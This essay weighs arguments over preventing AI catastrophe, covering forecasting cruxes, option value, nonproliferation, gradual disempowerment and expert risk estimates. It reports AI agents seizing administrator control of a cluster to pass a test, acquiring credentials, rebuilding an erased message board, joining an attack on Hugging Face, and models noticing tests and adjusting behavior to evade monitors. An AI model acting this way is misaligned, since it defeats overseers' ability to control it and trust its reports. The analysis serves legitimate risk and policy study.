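The same comments quote several AI safety researchers on what people can learn beforehand. Paul Christiano expects experiments with weaker systems to teach a lot about alignment, and Joe Carlsmith stresses that people can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching an AI that tries to take over. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the question is whether people will learn enough. Put that way, both sides accept that there is a first critical try and that earlier experiments help, but they disagree about how well the lessons from weaker systems will carry over, and no historical analogy can settle that disagreement.

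In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith also asks whether people could avoid the critical try altogether, and recommends keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system could take over if it tried. A group of cooperating AI systems would be harder to guard against. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, gives that worry some support.

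Lawfare's review concludes that the book's thesis remains unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. That is a fair verdict on the prediction that everyone will die, but a substantial chance of failure would be enough to make the case for prevention.

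### Whether the true risk could be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a meaningful number into the formula. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and the 2% only reflected imprecise measurements, which later observations improved. An estimate of, say, 10% for the risk of nuclear war in the next decade is different in their view, because it reflects how unpredictable events are, which more observation won't resolve.

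Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimates of AI risk. Car insurers have records of similar accidents and poker players have exact odds, but forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither. They would rather have governments pay for research and monitor how people use AI.

The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction is incoherent. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. In another exercise, two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone with perfect foresight would put each risk at either 0% or 100%, so the two cases differ only in degree.

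The group argues that giving speculative risks low priority would be a mistake even if the distinction made sense. It cites an article from March 3, 2020, in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two reactions to the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic, while others thought that this required too many unproven assumptions and that the world rarely changes so fast. Governments that waited for certainty would have acted too late. The group expects the objection that it picked a favorable example and ignored false alarms, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It replies that extreme uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if safety were certain. That is right, but we also can't tell from one correct alarm how often such alarms are correct.

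The possibility that the risk is zero does lower the long-run chance of catastrophe, even if the average yearly risk stays the same. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI carries a yearly risk of 2.5%, and an 80% chance that it carries none. The average is still 0.5% a year, but the chance of catastrophe over 50 years is about 14%, compared with 22% if the yearly risk were certain to be 0.5%. Research would be extremely valuable, because it could reveal which case is true. But if it took five years and AI development went on as usual, the chance of a catastrophe before the answer arrived would be about 2.4%. Astronomers didn't face this problem, because observing an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit Earth.

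### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Some critics think the argument would make almost any restriction on people alive today seem worthwhile. If humanity's future could contain ten quadrillion lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average. Cremer and Kemp describe an influential approach to existential risk that recognizes an overwhelming moral duty to secure such a future, including through "exceptional actions". Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

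But the case for prevention doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or future generations. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, an extinction risk of 0.5% a year amounts to an average of 40 million deaths a year, while a risk of one in a trillion a year amounts to less than one death a century. One can consistently demand prevention of the first risk and ignore the second. Tiny probabilities can also count against prevention, because a world authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere might have some small chance of becoming a permanent tyranny.

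The objection about freedom is harder to answer, though developers also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and those people can reasonably reject that risk too. A government that wants to restrict AI should at least have to give reasons that don't depend on one particular view of the far future.

### The case against nonproliferation

The skeptics' most practical objection concerns nonproliferation, or limiting who can build or obtain a dangerous capability. Governments might do this through licenses, export controls or bans on open-weight models. In their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, international inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

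AI has no equivalent, because its core techniques are widely known and training costs keep falling. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to the best closed models, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop.

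Critics of this argument can cite past attempts at prevention that were later narrowed or undone. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid these restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking.

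Their 2025 essay adds that nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If everyone relies on a few permitted models, a flaw in one of them exposes all its users, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at the companies that own those models would have the deep access that safety research needs. A single theft or a cheaper training method could also suddenly make powerful models widely available, and a society that had relied on restricting them would have few other defenses.

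This is a strong case against nonproliferation as the main defense against misuse, but a weaker one against short delays. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. A delay of a few months may be well worth having when a release can't be undone.

The case also applies less directly to the danger Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so a limit on new frontier training would at first involve far fewer people than a ban on spreading existing methods. But other developers are only months behind, so a limit on the leaders alone would soon stop protecting anyone. Extending it to every country would raise the same enforcement problems again.

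Supporters of prevention should count concentrated power as another harm that may be hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that the open models they favor might let one escape control. They don't think compromise can remove the conflict between nonproliferation and openness.

### The value of waiting to learn

Economists have studied a less dramatic version of this choice since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed irreversible decisions such as building over a natural area. They showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now usually called option value, if better information will arrive later.

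A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces such a choice. Suppose publication brings $10 million in benefits in the first year. After that, the model has a 60% chance of proving harmless and bringing another $20 million, and a 40% chance of proving harmful and costing $30 million. Publishing now is worth 10 + 12 − 12, or $10 million on average. If a year of study would reveal which outcome to expect, the developer could wait, publish only if the model is harmless, and gain $12 million on average. Waiting is better, even though publishing now would have a net benefit on average.

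Changing who can withdraw the model, or how people learn about it, changes the answer:

| | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw it, and study reveals the harm | $10 million | $12 million |
| The developer can withdraw it, and study reveals the harm | $22 million | $12 million |
| Nobody can withdraw it, and only use reveals the harm | $10 million | $0 |

The middle row could apply to a model that stays on the developer's own servers. In the bottom row, the developer knows no more after a year than before, so waiting only loses the first year's benefits.

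### Does learning require use?

The top and bottom rows correspond roughly to two economic models of AI adoption that reach opposite conclusions. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy that can adopt a new technology sector by sector. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. A sector should adopt it once

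current gain > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

where μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. Every year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors adopt.

In the example, μ starts at 20%, the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, but almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when the benefits keep growing so quickly. This result holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces; otherwise, faster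 improvement favors faster adoption.

In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, so the 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, identifies Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption, which is that people learn about harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that people discover harms only through use. Under that assumption, wider use makes people more likely to notice a harm in time to respond.

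In a simple version of Gans's model, using AI for a year brings a benefit of 1, but also a loss of 4 if the AI is harmful. If society cannot learn whether the AI is harmful, it should use it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If a year of full use would reveal whether it is harmful and people could then stop, the threshold rises to 40%, because society can accept an expected loss in the first year in exchange for a better decision in the next. When adoption is irreversible, Gans argues that a regulator who was inclined to allow AI should become more cautious, but one who was inclined to forbid it may have reason to allow a little.

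Both assumptions are true of some AI harms. Developers can test a model's hacking ability without releasing it to anyone. But Gans points out that researchers can't learn in a laboratory how students will change their habits over several years, or what a new social media algorithm will do once everyone uses it. Faster adoption has an advantage for these harms, at least while people can still reverse it.

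The argument for learning through use doesn't extend to extinction. In Gans's model, the regulator always survives to make another decision after bad news. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that have recent precedents, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, wider use of the technology brings it closer without giving any useful warning.

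Companies can often run a small trial instead of choosing between waiting and full use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies' decisions to adopt AI, finds that a pilot can teach a company how to use the technology without committing it to a particular system. Waiting also keeps the choice open, but teaches the company less. Drawing on earlier research, the paper cautions that this reasoning holds only when the potential harm is limited. A trial of payroll software meets that condition, but a test of hacking agents on a computer with a route to the internet may not, as OpenAI found.

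### Slow catastrophes

An irreversible loss can begin without a dramatic failure. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their 2025 essay, distinguishes "decisive" existential risks, such as an open takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, security weaknesses and damage to political and economic institutions build up until society can't withstand a shock it would once have survived.

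Jan Kulveit and coauthors describe an even quieter path to irreversible harm in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Ordinary people have influence because governments need them to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies need them as workers and customers. If AI takes over most of this work, governments and companies will have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system ever rebels. Each step may look sensible, since a tax office that automates saves money and a country that refuses to automate may fall behind its rivals.

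A slow loss can still become permanent. Suppose people need at least half of their present influence to reverse a bad arrangement, and lose 5% of what remains each year. They fall below half in the fourteenth year, though no single year looked like an emergency. If they need ten years to agree on a response and carry it out, they have to start by about the fourth year, when they still have more than 80% of their influence.

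Yudkowsky describes a physical example, the Mars Observer spacecraft, which flew normally for about eleven months and then went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapors had built up in its pipes throughout the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, one reader describes such cases as failures of control, in which a system goes off course faster than anyone can detect and correct it. On this view, even a slow change is safe only if people can correct it faster than it progresses.

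Narayanan and Kapoor consider the erosion of institutions more important than a superintelligent takeover. They attribute it to people and organizations using AI to pursue their own interests, and they think it is unlikely to become existential. Many societies have recovered from tyranny and corruption, which gives this view some support. Kulveit and coauthors would answer that those recoveries relied on the influence of soldiers and workers, whom rulers needed and who could refuse to cooperate, and that AI might remove this influence. This is plausible, but it is an extrapolation from how institutions worked in the past.

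Reserves help little here because nobody can file a claim for a gradual loss of influence. Ordinary prevention is also difficult, since there may be no single dangerous release to block. Keeping AI's role reversible would probably help more, for example by retaining staff who can still do a job that AI has taken over. In a 2024 commentary, Gans similarly calls for changes to institutions and infrastructure that would make AI adoption easier to undo.

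### Preventing some failures and paying for the rest

Acemoglu and Lensman propose a mixed rule they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where the technology could do only limited harm may adopt it freely, while the most dangerous sectors must wait until a set date. In their model, some version of this rule always improves on no regulation if firms bear only part of the harm they cause.

It makes more sense to sort AI by whether people could undo a mistake than by sector. Narayanan and Kapoor note that tasks within a single field such as insurance can range from reading scanned forms to deciding who receives benefits. A model that escapes from a test doesn't belong to any sector.

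Under such a rule, a developer could release an ordinary chatbot from its own servers without asking permission, provided it carried insurance and paid for any harm. The developer would need approval for a short list of steps that might make an error impossible to correct. These could include publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities, testing a powerful hacking agent on machines connected to the internet, and letting AI systems control their own monitoring.

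If approval delayed 100 releases a year at a cost of $50 million each, the total would be $5 billion a year. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, and counting only people alive today, the rule would justify its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by about one in 16 million. The required reduction is small, but nobody could measure it, and a badly designed rule could easily raise the risk by as much.

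Regulators could also limit how fast a developer moves without forbidding anything permanently. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning both from using a technology and from the passage of time. They recommend a cap on how much a developer can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A developer can still go slower if it privately knows of a danger, but it can't exceed the cap to profit from a gamble. In their model, no other kind of rule guarantees a better worst-case result, whatever the developer knows and however much it likes risk.

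Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the cap, who should decide and how to enforce it. They also think the 2023 call for a six-month pause on training the largest models looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face. That attack did limited damage, so it doesn't clearly refute their view.

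The best time for a pause depends on what safety researchers can accomplish during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause with a later one. Pausing later lets researchers study stronger models and gives their findings less time to go out of date, but it leaves the earlier stages unprotected. The early pause is better in the paper's basic case, where research is equally productive at every stage and its lessons carry over fully to later models. A later pause is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have lost their value.

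Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them, as the encryption controls did. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by making each approval requirement expire after two or three years unless they vote to renew it. By then they would know whether the regulator had stopped anything dangerous, how many harmless releases it had delayed, and whether developers had found a reliable way to undo the step that required approval.

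## The factual questions that divide the two sides

A law that expires after two or three years is easier to judge if the people arguing over it have said beforehand what would change their minds. A crux is a factual question whose answer would change a person's position. Suppose a skeptic would support licensing for AI developers if models could reliably hide misbehavior from monitors. Whether models can do this is a crux for the skeptic. The effect of AI on economic growth isn't a crux if it wouldn't change the skeptic's position on licensing.

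*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) instructs language models to look for cruxes by listing the smaller questions a forecast depends on, keeping those that reasonable forecasters would answer differently, and stating each as a neutral question with two contradictory answers.

### How to test a crux

Each side first writes down how likely it thinks the event in question is. It then says how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened, and how likely if it didn't. The numbers have to fit together:

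P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7%. Because she has written these estimates down, she can't later treat an uneventful decade as confirmation of her fears.

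The formula also limits how much a confident person can expect to change their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that possibility alone would push the average of their possible future estimates over 0.1%.

### Two months of structured disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues ran their study for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. They recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records of short-term prediction. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. Participants read, made forecasts and debated members of the other group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant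 spent 31.

The two groups' estimates barely converged. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

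The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. These five cruxes show how differently the groups would react to the same news. Each figure is a group median, so the rows don't fit the formula exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / skeptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Skeptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not |
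|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster sees at least a 5% risk of extinction from AI | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
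| AI solves novel math problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Answering the question about replication and shutdown would narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only by about 5%. Most of that narrowing would come from a negative finding, which would make the concerned group somewhat less worried. A positive finding would make the skeptics ten times as worried, but they gave it only a 1% chance.

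The most informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The skeptics wouldn't have changed their views if leading alignment researchers had become more optimistic. Several popular topics, including faster American economic growth and mandatory testing of AI systems, made no difference to the median member of either group.

The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the skeptics and 2045 in the concerned group. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether society has decades or centuries to learn.

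The skeptics also started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because history contains no examples. Another agreed, but replied that a long argument is still probably wrong if it can't persuade people with good forecasting records. Both points are sound, but most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions about the next two years, so it is little help in judging who is right about 2100.

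The study doesn't show what experts in general believe. It had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended many of the concerned participants.

### Which forecasts have come due

Most of the study's questions have a deadline in 2030, so nobody can score the two groups properly yet. An earlier tournament by the same institute has one clear result. In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores in July 2026, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, so the superforecasters were at least nine years too late and the experts at least four.

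The answer to the question about novel math problems is now also very probably yes, which both groups had thought unlikely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. By the groups' own forecasts, though, this should not make either of them much more or less worried. The concerned group's median estimate was slightly lower if AI succeeded.

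The question about disabling a power-seeking system is harder to score. In July 2026 OpenAI shut down a family of research models whose agents had taken administrator control of one of its clusters. The shutdown might count, but someone could reply that the agents took control only to pass a test. A panel would have to decide what "power-seeking" covers, and its decision would matter more to the concerned group than to the skeptics.

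The same summer's events are relevant to the question about replication, since agents acquired credentials and rebuilt their message board after OpenAI had erased it. But they don't settle the question, because METR or a similar evaluator would have to conclude that AI can also replicate by itself and avoid deactivation in the wild.

### Asking the same people repeatedly

A single study can't show whose opinion is changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, describes a three-year panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, who will make forecasts that people can later check. In early results, experts expected AI to have large effects on work, science and other parts of life by 2040, but disagreed widely about the speed.

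Two later rounds from the Forecasting Research Institute address the dispute more directly. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers forecasts of whether AI that improves AI will set off an explosion in capabilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* returns to a question from the panel's first round, in the summer of 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. If experts and superforecasters move in the same direction after an incident, that would be some evidence that the incident bears on a factual question behind the dispute. The institute had to correct its first report because of an error about a question that involved predicting other people's answers, which shows how much survey wording can matter.

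### What the opposing authors agree on

In July 2025, authors from the two best-known opposing camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk that November, lists 11 points of agreement.

Both sides thought that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also thought that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that evaluations often miss misbehavior, and that current AI shouldn't control critical systems. Both supported independent audits and whistleblower protections, and considered rapid, secret improvement in AI dangerous.

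They still disagreed about self-improving AI and about whether people can control AI without aligning it. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan thought building it would require long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace.

Both camps predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious. The 2026 results contradict the prediction for mathematics, at least where people did little to guide the work, but a proof doesn't require the laboratory experiments that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to slow other sciences. The error is uncomfortable for both camps because their agreement had seemed a good reason for confidence.

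The authors said they were working together on measurements that would show early which of the two futures was arriving.

### Expert probabilities in fall 2026

Some prominent researchers have since given much higher or more immediate estimates. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) carries a BBC report on Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who considered the risk from existing models low but worried that AI might soon improve itself.

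Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave two estimates in November. In a lecture in Toronto (reported in Wells 2026, *Driverless*), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave an estimate for the next year, speaking as a private citizen.

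| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group, 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI "could kill all humans" | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
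| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover if development goes as fast as possible | Next three years | "Something like a coin flip" |

Christiano's estimates are consistent with each other. A 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year if spread evenly, and he told Patel the yearly risk would be significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead.

The skeptics' 0.12%, spread evenly to 2100, is about one in 64,000 a year, thousands of times lower than Christiano's figure. But the two figures are for different events. The 2023 study counted a collapse only if the population fell below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A takeover that left a billion people alive and fairly prosperous, but permanently powerless, wouldn't count. The skeptics also expected most of the danger to come late, and they made their forecasts before the incidents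 of 2026.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't give a more recent skeptical estimate, because they doubt that anyone can estimate the risk meaningfully. Their position is consistent but harder to test than Christiano's. They could still estimate the probability of specific observations, such as a model evading every monitor for a month.

Hubinger and Christiano know the technology well, but two people who chose to speak out don't represent their profession. Other warnings describe what AI might be able to do but give no probability that it will happen. For example, according to the Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that without more time for safeguards, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year.

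### Six cruxes and how to measure them

The following table condenses the two sides' expectations. The indicators are suggestions, and neither side has agreed to them.

| Question | Skeptics of strict rules expect | Supporters of prevention expect | Indicator | Can ordinary incidents settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do small failures of the same kind precede large ones? | Usually, because clumsy misbehavior comes before competent misbehavior | Not reliably, because a capable model may hide until it can succeed | Share of serious incidents that followed a milder one with the same cause | Only for failures that people survive; otherwise perhaps only a catastrophe |
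| Do defenses spread before dangerous capabilities do? | Yes, if governments and companies invest in them | No, because attackers adopt new models faster than hospitals and utilities upgrade | Months until a downloadable model has the capability, compared with months until most exposed organizations have the defense | Largely for hacking, much less for biological weapons |
| How heavy is the tail of losses? | Light enough, or limited enough, for reserves to cover most expected harm | So heavy that rare disasters dominate | Share of all losses that comes from the largest 1% of incidents | Only slowly, and not for losses far larger than any so far |
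| Does misbehavior stay detectable as models improve? | Yes, with better monitoring and limits on access | Less and less, as models learn to recognize tests and evade monitors | Share of deliberately planted misbehavior that monitors catch in each model generation | Partly; a model that hides well might reveal itself only in a catastrophe |
| Does AI-run research outpace institutional correction? | No, because experiments, data and laws limit its speed | Yes, once AI automates most AI research | Months between major gains in capability, compared with months needed to fix a serious problem | The speeds, yes; whether people lose control, perhaps only a catastrophe |
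| Do companies adopt lessons from one another's incidents? | Yes, with disclosure and liability | Too slowly, because companies compete and keep secrets | Share of leading developers that adopt a published safeguard within 90 days, and repeats of the same failure elsewhere | Yes |

The spread of lessons is the easiest to measure. If one developer publishes a better way to isolate its tests, an auditor can count how many rivals have adopted it three months later. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. This is modest evidence against the skeptics, since both companies had the same kind of weakness. But securing systems against outsiders is a different problem from containing AI agents, and repeats of one particular failure would be stronger evidence.

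Whether defenses spread fast enough depends on how soon attackers can get a new AI capability and how long defenders take to prepare for it. Suppose a downloadable model gains a new hacking ability six months after the best closed model does. If most hospitals have fixed the relevant flaws within four months, they are ready in time. If they need a year, attackers have six months to use the model against them. Averages could hide the problem, because attackers can target the hospitals that take longest to fix the flaws.

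Christiano thinks it would take at least several months, and possibly six to 12, to secure the leading developers against theft. He also sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down. If both estimates are right, superintelligence could easily arrive before the developers are secure. Lawmaking is even slower. If a safety law takes 18 months to apply and developers produce a major new generation each year, regulators fall one or two generations behind. If AI-run research shortens the interval to three months, they fall six behind.

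A single $1 trillion accident would show that enormous losses are possible, but ten years without one would be very weak evidence that they are not.

Detection is harder to measure because nobody can count missed misbehavior. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano has warned that models can notice when they are being tested and are already adjusting their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants. Testers can solve part of the counting problem by planting known cases. If monitors catch 97 of 100 examples of sabotage hidden in the records of one model's work, but only 80 of 100 for the next generation, detection is getting worse. But people design the planted examples, and a model more capable than its testers might hide misbehavior in ways the testers wouldn't think of.

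### When only a catastrophe would settle the question

Ordinary incidents can help settle the dispute only if the two sides expect different things from them. Suppose skeptics expect 95% of serious incidents to follow a milder one with the same cause, while supporters of prevention expect only 70%. If ten serious incidents in a row have such a precursor, that result is about 21 times as likely under the skeptics' theory as under the rival one. Someone who had considered the two theories equally likely should now be about 95% confident in the skeptics' theory.

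But a supporter of prevention could also expect 95% of survivable incidents to have precursors and make an exception only for a takeover by a model that hides. Both theories would then predict the same record of incidents, so an undecided person would stay at 50% however many occurred. The takeover itself might be the first observation that could distinguish the two theories.

A theory that predicts nothing unusual before a catastrophe is very hard to refute, but supporters of prevention can't fairly treat that as proof that they are right. Skeptics also can't cite the long record of precursors as evidence against such a theory. Both sides can make progress by testing for something the hidden danger would require. A takeover by a concealed group of agents, for instance, requires agents that can coordinate for a long time without anyone noticing. Evaluators can try to produce this coordination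 in a well-isolated test, and both sides can say beforehand what they expect.

The two sides could also commit in advance to how they would respond to the results. Skeptics might agree to support a pause if monitors missed more than a fifth of planted sabotage in two successive generations. Supporters of prevention might agree to relax some rules if monitors caught 99% of it in three successive generations. Such thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would make it harder for either side to explain away an inconvenient result.

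### Disputes that facts can't settle

Most of the disagreement seems to be about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzed what leading AI optimists and pessimists said on the Lex Fridman podcast, found that they differed mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over morality. That fits the 2023 study, in which both groups thought extinction would be terrible but disagreed about how likely it was.

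People can also agree on policy without agreeing on the facts. One of the skeptics in the 2023 study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. For that participant, most of the gap the researchers were trying to explain made no difference to policy.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about a rule. Suppose everyone accepts that a rule would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and cost 2% of the world's output for ten years. With eight billion people alive, the rule saves 8 million lives on average. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, it costs $24 trillion. The benefit is $80 trillion at the American regulators' figure of roughly $10 million per life, which easily justifies the rule, but only $16 trillion at $2 million per life, which doesn't. A government can't learn from incident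 reports which figure to use, or how much weight to give people who haven't been born.

Liberty is even harder to include in such a calculation. One person may accept licensing for AI research if it makes a disaster slightly less likely, while another may think the state has to prove a danger before it restricts anyone. They disagree about who should bear the harm from a mistake, and more data won't necessarily resolve that.

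Some objections that sound like differences of value also contain a prediction. People who oppose emergency powers over AI often fear that governments will keep those powers after the emergency ends. Researchers can study how often governments have kept earlier emergency powers and how well expiry dates worked. Their findings might persuade someone who objects only to permanent restrictions, but not someone who thinks even a temporary ban on publishing research is wrong.
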